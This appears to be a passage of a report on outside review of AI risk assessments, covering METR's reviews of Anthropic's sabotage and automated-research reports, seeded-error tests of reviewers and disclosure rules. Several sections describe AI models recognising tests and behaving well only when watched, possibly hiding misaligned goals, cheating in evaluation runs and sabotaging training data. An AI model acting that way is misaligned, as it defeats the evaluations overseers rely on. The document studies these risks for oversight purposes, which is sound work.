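Forecasters in a debate argue from much the same public evidence, but an AI developer also has test results, training records and staff experience that outsiders can't see. To check the developer's view of a risk, outside reviewers need access to that evidence as well as a chance to argue with the developer. The best-known precedent for such a review comes from nuclear power.

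### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, published the *Reactor Safety Study*, the first full attempt to calculate the risk of accidents at nuclear power stations. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, or one melt every 200 years across 100 reactors. According to the executive summary, an accident that killed 1,000 people was about as likely as a meteorite strike that did the same, roughly once in a million years.

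Critics found the summary too reassuring, and the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to examine the study. The group, which reported in 1978, supported the method of tracing chains of failures and wanted the NRC to use it more widely. But it couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low, and it thought the study greatly understated their uncertainty. It also found the calculations hard to follow and thought the executive summary described the study poorly.

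In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after operators misread a small loss of coolant. Rasmussen's team had given small leaks and operator error a lot of weight, so the accident increased support for their method.

### Effective challenge in banking

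American bank supervisors call this kind of review "effective challenge". In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance telling banks to have their financial models critically analyzed by objective, informed people who can find a model's limits and get it changed. These reviewers need enough competence, enough influence that managers can't ignore them, and the right incentives, which they lack if their bonuses depend on launching the product. They may work for the bank if they are sufficiently separate from the people who built the model.

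The guidance was never binding, and the supervisors apparently replaced the 2011 text with a looser version in April 2026. The 2011 definition is still a useful standard for AI, where reviewers have plenty of competence but their influence is much less certain.

### Verdicts in words

AI developers' risk reports mostly end in a phrase such as "very low" and give no probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) builds its case from claims of this kind, including that Anthropic's AI models are "unlikely" to have strong covert capabilities and that severe and pervasive misalignment (an AI model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend) is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. A commentary on a security blog, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the overall rating for misalignment rose from "very low" in the previous edition to "low".

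These reports are still partly quantitative, because the words they use to describe risk are based on test scores, thresholds and counts of survey answers. The judgment lies in the last step, where someone decides that a score justifies a particular word. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" covers anything from 0 to 10 percent, and for a catastrophe most of the differences that matter fall within that range. A reviewer can't run a sensitivity analysis on a phrase, so the reviewer has to go through each inference and ask whether the verdict would change if it failed.

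### The pilot review

In 2025, METR, whose time-horizon measurements were used in the AI 2027 forecast, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Sabotage here means actions an AI model takes on its own initiative that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which announced the report, described it as practice for possible future duties under Anthropic's own safety policy and put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible".

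METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took ten weeks, from 20 August to 28 October. The reviewers had the unredacted report, a parallel review by an internal Anthropic team, samples of test data and answers to follow-up questions. They also gave Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions that they expected the report's argument to depend on, for example that no one had trained the AI model to hide an ability. The checklist was in effect an assumption register written by the reviewer. METR published it but couldn't publish Anthropic's answers. It asked to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, and had interviewed one by the time of publication.

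The checklist produced the most important correction. AI models of this kind write out their reasoning before they act, and Anthropic treated this text as evidence about their motives. That evidence is weaker if training has discouraged a model from writing down anything incriminating. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report.

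METR agreed with the conclusion but not with all of the reasoning. For example, part of Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 couldn't carry out complicated plans was that users could easily trick it into breaking its rules. METR thought this was barely evidence, since being easy to trick has little to do with skill. It also thought Opus 4 might have learned to recognise tests without reasoning about them in writing. And Anthropic hadn't explained how it judged the difficulty of some forms of sabotage, such as corrupting the data used to train future AI models, which current systems might be able to do if the company took no precautions.

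More generally, METR wanted Anthropic to specify which evidence was critical, so that readers would know what finding would overturn the conclusion.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR received it on 11 February 2026, asked more than two dozen questions, and sent back a draft review two weeks later. Anthropic revised the report by 3 March. METR then reviewed the revised text and published both reviews. In a covering note, METR (2026) recommends the first review because it describes the report as originally received. Readers who had only the second would not know what METR had objected to. The IPCC does something similar on a larger scale by publishing comments on its drafts.

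The first version, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), again accepts that the risk was very low but not negligible. One of METR's two main objections concerned Anthropic's behavioural tests, which put Opus 4.6 into invented situations where a badly motivated AI model might misbehave. Anthropic generated many of these scenarios afresh so that Opus 4.6 couldn't have learned them. METR expected that AI models could still tell that the situations were artificial, and a model that detects it is being tested may behave well for that reason alone.

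Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 2 percent chance that an AI model has dangerous goals, that the tests catch 90 percent of such models, and that harmless models always pass. After a pass, the chance of dangerous goals is 0.002 / (0.98 + 0.002), or about 0.2 percent. If most dangerous models recognise the tests, so that the tests catch only 20 percent of them, the chance after a pass is 0.016 / (0.98 + 0.016), or 1.6 percent, which is about eight times as high. METR therefore wanted Anthropic to measure how often its AI models recognise tests and how much this changes their behaviour.

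In its own time-horizon tests, METR had also found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for the previous model, Opus 4.5, although it hadn't checked the two models in the same way. The cheating was not serious in itself, but it suggested that Anthropic's assessment could miss other bad behaviour. METR rated itself "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 couldn't hide misaligned goals from that assessment.

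The other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 could not do. The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three had first answered that this was likely, and two that it was already possible. After Anthropic contacted these five employees, their answers changed to no.

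In private correspondence, Anthropic told METR that a test of covert sabotage had methodological problems, and that Opus 4.6 was probably less capable of covert sabotage than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that result, but slightly more inclined to expect uncaught errors in the other experiments.

Anthropic's revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones. For example, METR had objected that Anthropic's argument for harmless goals covered only one stage of training, when dangerous goals might also arise at others. It had also asked for clearer statements of which abilities sabotage would require. But the second version of METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) keeps both main objections and the "uncertain" rating. Three weeks gave Anthropic enough time to fix its arguments, with little left for new experiments.

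METR also wanted Anthropic to restore a key assumption from the pilot report, that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. If one did, perhaps with weaker safeguards, the argument against sabotage risk at other companies would be much weaker. The omission would have been easy to miss without the pilot report for comparison.

### The survey's wording

The third review covered a different risk, that AI could automate research and so speed up the arrival of other dangerous technology. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated this risk very low for Opus 4.6 and less capable models. AI models had reached the top of most of Anthropic's relevant tests, so the company again relied primarily on the survey of 16 employees. METR began its review on 6 March, sent a draft on 14 April, delivered two versions on 27 April, and published both in May.

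METR saw the survey questions this time, and its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would have given the same result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40 percent or at 0.1 percent. Anthropic could reasonably report that nobody thought the threshold likely to be met, but it couldn't infer that the risk was very low. METR suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people write in any percentage.

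The survey's introduction described employees' answers as a main input to ruling the capability in or out, and the key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this might nudge people towards reassuring answers. Only the five employees who gave alarming answers got a follow-up message. If any of the other eleven had also misunderstood the question, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed the five to change their minds, but it received only summaries of those conversations.

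One of the five had never directly answered the question. In its summary of the original review, METR (2026) objects that Anthropic counted this missing response as negative. METR expected Anthropic to correct this and to add that the survey had asked about only "modest" improvements to the software around the AI model. METR therefore dropped both objections from the updated review.

The rest of the argument also had gaps. Anthropic used AI research as an early indicator for every other field without showing that AI research would be automated first. It also treated the lack of full automation as enough for a low rating. METR pointed out that progress could still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering and experiments while people only chose the direction.

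METR agreed that the risk was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this and would probably have disagreed if it had seen only that evidence. It based its agreement on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field. Lewis's group, by contrast, had trusted the method but doubted the number.

| | Pilot | Opus 4.6 | Automated research |
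|---|---|---|---|
| Time from official start to final text | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 7 weeks |
| METR accepts the conclusion | Yes | Yes | Yes, on other evidence |
| Significant issues before revision | 6 | 8 | 5 |
| Significant issues after revision | 3 | 6 | 4 |

(METR wrote each review differently, so the counts are only a rough guide. They also can't show how many errors METR missed.)

Both 2026 reviews rely on the uneventful release of Opus 4.6. That is decent evidence about this model, but it comes only after release, too late to help anyone decide whether to release a model.

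### Later reviews and other developers

METR has since reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was far deeper and produced the first disagreement that might have practical consequences. The reviewers agree that catastrophic risk from the AI models of mid-July was low, but they think those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

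Part of the dispute was over Anthropic's public statement in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and acknowledged that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public wording accurately reported its central estimate, but it excluded the higher, more concerning values that the private version had left open.

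Other reviewers are starting to appear. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early talks with others. In the August report, Claude also reviews the assessment of its own risk. This might catch errors in the argument, but it doesn't help with the concern that Claude has hidden goals.

Outsiders have also scrutinised other developers, though less often by reviewing a published risk report. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's systems. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found their account far more informative than OpenAI's own, which he thought revealed little about the company's decisions and safety culture. An incident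 is easier to investigate than a forecast of risk because investigators can reconstruct a definite sequence of events.

### Who controls the review

Anthropic chose METR for these reviews and decided what METR could see. METR is a nonprofit funded by donations. It has said that it doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although they have given it free access to their models. METR therefore doesn't risk losing a fee, which is the most obvious conflict of interest for an auditor. But it still needs developers to invite it back, and they might not if a review embarrasses them.

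*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that such ties would disqualify a financial auditor, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports a related complaint that some evaluators are too close to the effective altruism movement.

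The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. METR can publish criticism but can't stop a release, and bank supervisors would probably say it lacks influence. The objection about friendship fairly describes the risk of bias, but it fits the published reviews less well. METR publicly called the evidence for one of Anthropic's main conclusions inadequate while the company held a veto.

That veto covered both 2026 reviews of Opus 4.6 and the lightweight review in October. Anthropic never used it. An unused veto can still make reviewers more cautious, and readers can't know about a review that a company suppressed. METR had some protection in the spring because Anthropic let it say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders could have noticed if the review never appeared. METR wanted future agreements to let companies remove sensitive information but not block publication.

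Redactions also limit what readers can check. Anthropic removed five passages from the Opus 4.6 report, and METR, which had read them, thought the public lost little. For the deeper review in November, the terms allowed METR to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster, which is plausible for data on how to do AI research efficiently. The verdict of the deeper review is better informed, but readers have to take more of it on trust.

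In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they assess. Anthropic could meet another of the bank supervisors' conditions by letting someone else choose the reviewer. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, had the power to request an outside review of the August report but hadn't done so, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

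### Reviewing a case or building one

A reviewer who works through a developer's report accepts its list of dangers and its order of argument, much as FutureSearch accepted the equations behind AI 2027. METR was able to object that Anthropic had considered only full automation of research, but it didn't have the materials in that review to properly estimate the speedup Anthropic had left out.

For the October assessment of AI progress at Anthropic, the company gave METR interviews and internal data on training, computing power and unreleased AI models. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the increase. METR's team hadn't expected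 substantial acceleration, so the finding doesn't appear to reflect their expectations. However, the range is wide, and METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Reviewers who build a separate case can also compare companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine the danger of AI agents going rogue inside their organisations. METR chose the questions, ran tests and wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report* (2026), the companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control over the public report. This put METR in a stronger position than if it had commented on four separate documents that defined terms differently and meant different things by "low".

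Checking a developer's case is still worthwhile, because the developer knows where the evidence is and has to defend its reasoning in writing. Without Anthropic's claim about training pressure, METR would have had nothing specific to question. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and was writing in a personal capacity, thinks talk of "auditing" is premature (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but AI developers don't yet make standardized claims about loss of control that anyone could cleanly verify. There is also no agreed way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. For now, reviewers of these reports mostly weigh the developer's expert judgment against their own.

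## Whether reviewers notice planted errors

METR's reviews list the problems it found in Anthropic's reports, but they can't show how many it missed. A seeded-error test can estimate that number for any kind of review. Someone puts known mistakes into a document, sends it through the normal review and counts how many the reviewers catch. Suppose they catch 6 of 10 planted errors in a risk model and find 9 genuine ones. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the model had about 9 / 0.6 = 15 genuine errors, and the reviewers missed about 6.

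*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) provides some support for that assumption. It describes an experiment in which people looked for errors that others had made naturally while building spreadsheets. They found 54 of 97, or 56 percent, which is similar to the rate in studies with planted errors.

### SaferAI's test

SaferAI tested whether a specialist would notice planted errors when he reviewed one of its baselines, which covered ransomware attacks on smaller companies. He had twelve probabilities to check, each with a written rationale. For three of them, the team had replaced the figures and rewritten the rationale to match.

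| Attack step | Original best guess (range) | Planted best guess (range) | Reviewer's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% (20–90%) | 85% (60–95%) | Probably a little high; suggests 60% (40–80%) |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% (25–90%) | 90% (50–98%) | A little high |
| Collecting files to steal | 90% (75–95%) | 25% (10–40%) | Unlikely to be much of an obstacle |

He objected to all three, and Murray and colleagues conclude that their review process works as planned, at least for cyber risk.

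These were big errors. In a formula that multiplies the steps, the planted figure for running code would by itself raise the $102 million baseline to $173 million. The one for privileges would raise it to $131 million, and the one for collecting files would cut it to $28 million. Together they partly cancel out and give $62 million, so a reviewer who checked only whether the total looked reasonable would have had much less to notice.

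The false rationales were also hard to catch by looking up sources. The original entry for running code mentions that 6 percent of one security company's alerts concerned suspicious scripts. The planted entry cites the same statistic as evidence that defenders rarely spot such scripts. The reviewer relied on his own experience instead, replying that if defenders blocked the attack anywhere, it would be at this step or the next.

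His objection about privileges is less convincing evidence that he noticed the planted error. Murray and colleagues say that each of his comments puts him closer to the original figure than to the planted one. For privileges, that is true only if his best guess was below 80 percent. He gave no number, and someone who believed 85 percent could have written the same comment.

### What three out of three can support

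A reviewer who notices each error with probability p catches three out of three with probability p³. If p is 50 percent, this happens one time in eight. Even a reviewer who notices only 37 percent of errors would get a perfect score about one time in 20. To rule out rates below 80 percent with the same confidence, a reviewer would have to catch 14 out of 14.

Besides the small sample, the test has the problem that the appendix prints the reviewer's comments on the three falsified steps but not on the other nine, so readers can't tell whether he disputed any of the genuine figures. If he objected to only three of the twelve figures, the chance of picking the three false ones by luck was one in 220. If he objected to six, the chance of including all three by luck was one in 11. If he thought all twelve were a little high or low, the test doesn't show whether he can tell a false figure from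 a genuine one. SaferAI could settle this by publishing his comments on the other nine steps.

SaferAI had also warned him that this scenario might contain falsified values. The warning was fair to him, but it makes the test a poor guide to the other baseline reviews, where reviewers had less reason to be suspicious.

### Reviewers at medical journals

Journal reviewers do much worse. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues added eight errors to a medical paper and sent it out for review. The 221 reviewers who replied commented on two of the errors on average, and according to *The Peer Review Process*, none spotted more than five. One group didn't know it was in a study, and its results did not differ significantly from the others'. That suggests that knowing about a study makes little difference, although SaferAI's warning was more specific.

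In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether training helps reviewers. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three reports of clinical trials. About 600 reviewers for the BMJ, a British medical journal, agreed to take part. After reviewing the first report, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-study package, and a third got no training.

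| Average major errors found, out of nine | Self-study | Workshop | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second paper, 2–3 months after training | 3.14 | 2.96 | 2.13 |
| Third paper, about 6 months later | 3.37 | 3.18 | 2.71 |

By the third paper, the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for how well each group had started. About four in five of the trained reviewers had expected to improve. Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies and likewise found that training reviewers may slightly improve error detection. A team with a small budget should therefore pay for another reviewer before a workshop.

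Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) report in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that reviewers across all groups found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the major errors planted in the three papers, or about 30 percent. Reviewers most often noticed a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60 percent of those who recommended rejecting the paper mentioned it, compared with under 40 percent of the rest.

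Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper, so these averages probably understate what they could have found. SaferAI's reviewer had no such reason to stop, because he was commenting on twelve separate entries. Anyone commissioning a review of a risk model should ask for a response to every entry, not just an overall verdict.

Reviewers also look harder at results they don't like. *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), from the science editors' association EASE, summarizes a trial in which 210 reviewers received one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference, and reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version. Someone who already thinks AI risk is high might similarly overlook an error that raises the estimate. SaferAI planted two errors that raised the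 loss and one that lowered it. Planting errors in both directions is the right idea, but three errors are far too few to measure such a bias.

### Why several reviewers still miss the same errors

A risk model has more in common with a spreadsheet than with a medical paper. In *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, Panko (2016) reports that participants detected an average of 60 percent of errors across nine experiments with over 1,000 participants. Detection rates varied widely. In one experiment with experienced spreadsheet developers, three of the 14 errors were each caught by fewer than 10 percent of participants, and nobody caught all 14.

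*Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes another experiment, in which individuals caught 63 percent of errors and teams of three caught 83 percent. If every reviewer had an independent 63 percent chance of noticing each error, three reviewers would catch 1 − 0.37³, or 95 percent. The teams presumably fell short because some errors are hard for everyone to notice.

Extra reviewers are still worth having. Three scientists who each read 100 clinical trial reports together found most of the 479 discrepancies counted in *Frequency of discrepancies in retracted clinical trial reports versus unretracted reports*. Of these, 62 percent were noticed by only one of the three. A single reviewer, like the one specialist SaferAI used per baseline, would presumably have missed many of them.

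### AI systems that look for errors

In 2025 AI systems were poor at finding errors in published papers. For *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Son, Hong and colleagues collected 91 errors that researchers had acknowledged in their own published work. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21 percent of them. Only 6 percent of the problems it reported matched a known error, so a reader would have had to check about 15 false alarms for every correct one.

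Detection has improved a great deal since then. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, tested two methods on 29 errors in equations and proofs from the same collection. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55 percent of them. Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computing power on the difficult ones, found 90 percent. In one paper, Gemini's answer to the single request accepted a false mathematical claim that the tool disproved with a counterexample. Part of the rise since 2025 comes from testing only one type of error and grading the answers less strictly.

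Tests with planted errors give somewhat lower figures. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), the best system caught 72 percent of the errors, and six AI models together caught 83 percent. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and cost about 30 cents per paper. All the systems together caught 93.

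None of these three 2026 studies measured the false-alarm rate. Litvak's best system caught 71 planted errors but made 512 comments, and nobody has checked how many of the other comments identified real problems already in the papers. When Google offered its tool to authors at two computer science conferences, 56 percent of respondents at one and 65 percent at the other called its feedback mostly or entirely factual.

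The amount of text an AI reviewer receives at once also affects how many errors it finds. In *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro found 50 percent of planted errors when it received one document at a time and 2.8 percent when it received a large batch. It also reported errors that weren't there, including a "telepathic squirrel". A team should therefore give an AI system one step of a risk model at a time, with the relevant sources, rather than the whole file.

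An AI check is cheap, so there is little reason to skip it, provided a person verifies each objection. But these detection rates come from scientific papers and may not hold for risk models. Nguyen and colleagues also used a language model to write their planted errors, which may have made them easier for language models to spot.

### Errors that look plausible

All three of SaferAI's planted errors were implausible values, which a specialist can recognise from background knowledge. But a wrong equation can turn plausible inputs into a wrong answer, as when the fraud example gave $20 million instead of $100 million. Someone usually has to rework the calculation to find such an error, as titotal did with the AI 2027 growth curve.

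The AI tests provide little evidence about whether AI reviewers would notice judgment hidden in a risk model. Son and colleagues left out errors that a reader could detect only with outside data or code. In the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the best system caught 85 percent of errors in experimental design but only 47 percent of small changes to formulas, such as a reversed sign. A changed sign or subscript in a risk model can matter more than a badly worded paragraph, so the 72 percent average probably overstates how well AI reviewers would catch the errors that matter in these models.

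Omissions are even harder to notice, because nothing on the page looks wrong. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all deletions. One removed a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions. Panko also finds that people very rarely detect omissions in spreadsheets. A specialist could approve all twelve of SaferAI's probabilities and never think of an attack route that isn't on the list. If reviewers were asked to write down the routes they expect before opening the risk model, they could compare it with their own list.

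### A stronger test

A better test would use 24 planted errors and 12 reviewers. For the fraud model, the errors might look like this:

| Kind of error | Number | Example | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible value | 8 | The chance of getting into a network is 0.05 instead of 0.5 | Experience |
| Wrong equation | 8 | The code multiplies probabilities that aren't conditional on the earlier steps | Running or reworking the code |
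| Omission | 8 | Phishing is missing from the ways into the network | A list made before reading |

The organiser would prepare four versions of the risk model, each with two errors of each kind, and give each version to three reviewers who work separately. Some BMJ reviewers suspected that their document had been sabotaged, but six errors per version should be few enough to avoid making this obvious. Half of the errors should raise the estimated loss and half should lower it.

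With three reviewers for each error, there are 72 chances to catch one, or 24 for each kind. The detection rate for each kind would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, or somewhat more because some errors are harder to catch than others. That is precise enough to distinguish a rate of 80 percent from 30 percent, but not from 65 percent.

Each error appears in only one version, so the nine reviewers with the other versions see the correct entry. This gives 216 chances for a reviewer to raise a false alarm. Suppose reviewers challenge 60 percent of the planted errors and 20 percent of the same entries when they are correct. If 10 of every 100 entries in a real risk model are wrong, reviewers would challenge 6 of those and 18 correct ones. A challenged entry would then have a 25 percent chance of being wrong, compared with about 5 percent for an unchallenged one. Modelers would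 have good reason to recheck a challenged entry, but the challenge alone would not justify changing the number.

Someone outside the modelling team should choose the errors, preferably by reusing real mistakes from earlier drafts or other risk models. That person should also decide in advance what counts as catching an error. For a wrong value, the reviewer might have to give a figure closer to the original than to the planted one, so that "a little high" wouldn't count. Before reviewers agree to take part, they should know that any document might contain planted errors. Before publication, the organiser has to compare the final file with a clean copy to make sure no planted errors remain.

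A small team may struggle to recruit twelve specialists, since few of the people SaferAI approached agreed to join its expert panel. An easier option is to plant two errors in each of its nine baseline reviews, which would test detection 18 times without extra reviewers. If reviewers caught all 18 errors, that would rule out detection rates below about 85 percent, whereas a perfect score on the original test would rule out only rates below 37 percent.

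SaferAI should also test the review of its AI-generated estimates. Murray and colleagues had one expert check all the simulated experts' values, probably hundreds of them. Planting ten errors near the start of that list and ten near the end would show whether the expert was still paying attention by then.

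## What must be disclosed before outsiders can check a model

Even an attentive reviewer can't find a wrong equation in unpublished code. Each check described so far needs different materials, which even a long report can omit.

| Check | What outsiders need |
|---|---|
| Re-running the estimate | Equations, working code and every input value |
| Re-estimating it | The exact questions, the background the experts saw, and each expert's answers and reasons |
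| Sensitivity analysis | A range and distribution for each input, and how the inputs depend on one another |
| Pre-specification | The original plan and every later version, with dates |

Average answers aren't enough for re-estimation or sensitivity analysis. In the invented fraud example, suppose one expert expects 100 criminal groups and a 2 percent chance of success, while another expects 300 groups and 8 percent. The averages are 200 groups and 5 percent, which give a loss of $20 million a year, as before. Calculating the results separately for each expert gives 8 and 96 successes, which average 52, and an average loss of $26 million. An outsider can discover this difference only from a table with one row per expert, which can omit the experts' names.

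Checking estimates from simulated experts requires even more disclosure. To repeat SaferAI's work, an outsider needs the exact AI model that simulated the experts, every prompt, and the order in which SaferAI ranked the test tasks. BountyBench, one of its two hacking benchmarks, has no reliable ranking by difficulty, so Murray and colleagues had a language model rank the tasks in four ways and then merged the lists. Without the merged list, an outsider can't tell which of the simulated experts' answers applies to a given AI model.

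Repeating the work with people is expensive. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, its human panel cost $10,000 and took eight weeks for a single scenario. A second team that spent as much but unknowingly worded the questions differently would learn very little.

### What three groups have published

SaferAI has published its equations, its choice of distributions, one complete baseline, summaries of all nine risk models, the profiles of its simulated experts, and many of the reasons human and simulated experts gave. In December 2025, Murray and colleagues promised to release the rest of the experts' reasons, the prompts and code for the simulated panels, and an interactive tool for exploring the results.

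SaferAI has kept only part of this promise so far. In its post, it links to the code but doesn't mention the prompts, and it promises all nine fully estimated risk models "in the coming months". Neither the models nor the results tool appears to be public as of early December 2026. Outsiders can therefore rework the ransomware baseline line by line but can't do the same for the other eight scenarios.

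| | SaferAI's cyber risk models | AI 2027 timelines model | Anthropic's risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations | Yes | In the code, but mostly in words in the write-up | None, because the argument is in prose |
| Code | For the simulated experts | For the whole simulation | None |
| Individual answers | Many reasons, with more promised | Each forecaster's inputs | Survey totals |
| Uncertainty | Ranges for every input in one baseline | Ranges for most inputs | Verdicts such as "very low" |
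| Dated versions | One set of papers | Several revisions | Successive reports, plus METR's reviews of drafts |

The audit of AI 2027 by titotal showed that outsiders can find a faulty equation in public code even when the write-up barely explains it. A team with time to prepare only one thing for outsiders should prepare the code.

The comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, whose reports draw on unreleased AI models and internal research data. The AI 2027 forecasters had few secrets to protect because they used public test results and their own guesses. But the wording of a staff survey is hardly a trade secret, and METR needed it to discover how weak the survey was as evidence.

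### What the rules require

Three sets of rules, which Jackson and colleagues summarise, now push large AI developers to assess catastrophic risks.

The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is for developers of the most advanced AI models, who have extra duties under the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to model and estimate systemic risks. Measure 3.3, on risk modelling, calls for "state of the art" methods but doesn't define them, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are. *A Call for Better Risk Modelling* describes even the best current methodology as "nascent". A regulator would therefore find it hard to show that a company's method falls short.

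METR (2025) published a template, drawn mainly from the Code, to help companies write the safety frameworks they are expected to have. The template has sections on identifying and analysing risks, deciding whether to accept them, and estimating how soon a model will reach a higher risk tier. METR warns that a company using the template may not fully comply with the Code.

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, is more explicit about publication. According to Jackson and colleagues, it requires developers to assess risks that could contribute to events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and to publish their risk assessments and plans for reducing the risks. But Jackson and colleagues say that SB 53, like the EU's rules, largely leaves the method of assessment open. A company can therefore publish its conclusion and safeguards without giving outsiders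 enough information to recalculate its results.

Readers need the uncertainty as well as the average, as California's threshold shows. An expected loss of $20 million a year could come from forty frauds of $500,000 each, or from a 2 percent chance of a single $1 billion disaster. Only the disaster would come near the threshold, but a reader given only the expected loss couldn't tell which case the report described.

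New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to write and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as automated crime or AI-assisted bioweapons, and to report critical safety incidents. A framework explains how a company intends to manage risk, which is different from showing how it calculated a particular estimate. The incident reports may be more useful for checking risk models because they could show that an assumption has failed, but only if the people who maintain the models can see them.

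### STREAM

A voluntary standard is more detailed than these laws, but it covers only one input to a risk model. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out what developers should report about benchmark tests of an AI model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and include a three-page template.

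STREAM's checklist has 28 questions, though some are alternatives that depend on how the test was graded and whether human performance was measured for comparison. Some questions concern the test, such as how many items it has, who or what graded the answers, and how people performed on it. Others concern the AI model, including the exact version, the safeguards active during testing, and how testers drew out its abilities. Developers should also report the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty.

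These details can change what a score means. For instance, OpenAI converted a published test of laboratory protocols from multiple choice to open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues accept that this can make a test more valuable, but outsiders can't interpret the new scores unless the company documents the change.

The questions about interpretation come closest to exposing hidden judgment. Developers should state in advance what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and afterwards what finding would prove their conclusion wrong. They should also describe notable disagreements among the people who interpreted the results, and say how long those people had to do so before the AI model's release. A conclusion that staff reached in two days deserves less confidence than one they debated for a month, and readers currently have little chance of telling which is which.

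A developer can get a perfect STREAM score for a bad test, because the standard measures only reporting quality. It also doesn't cover the steps from a test score to harm, where SaferAI's experts had to do most of their guessing. A risk modeler could adapt many of STREAM's questions, for example by reporting how experts arrived at each parameter instead of how graders scored each answer. The modeler would also need to list the scenarios they considered and rejected. Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems, so readers often can't tell whether a missing scenario was ruled out or overlooked.

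### Audits with graded access

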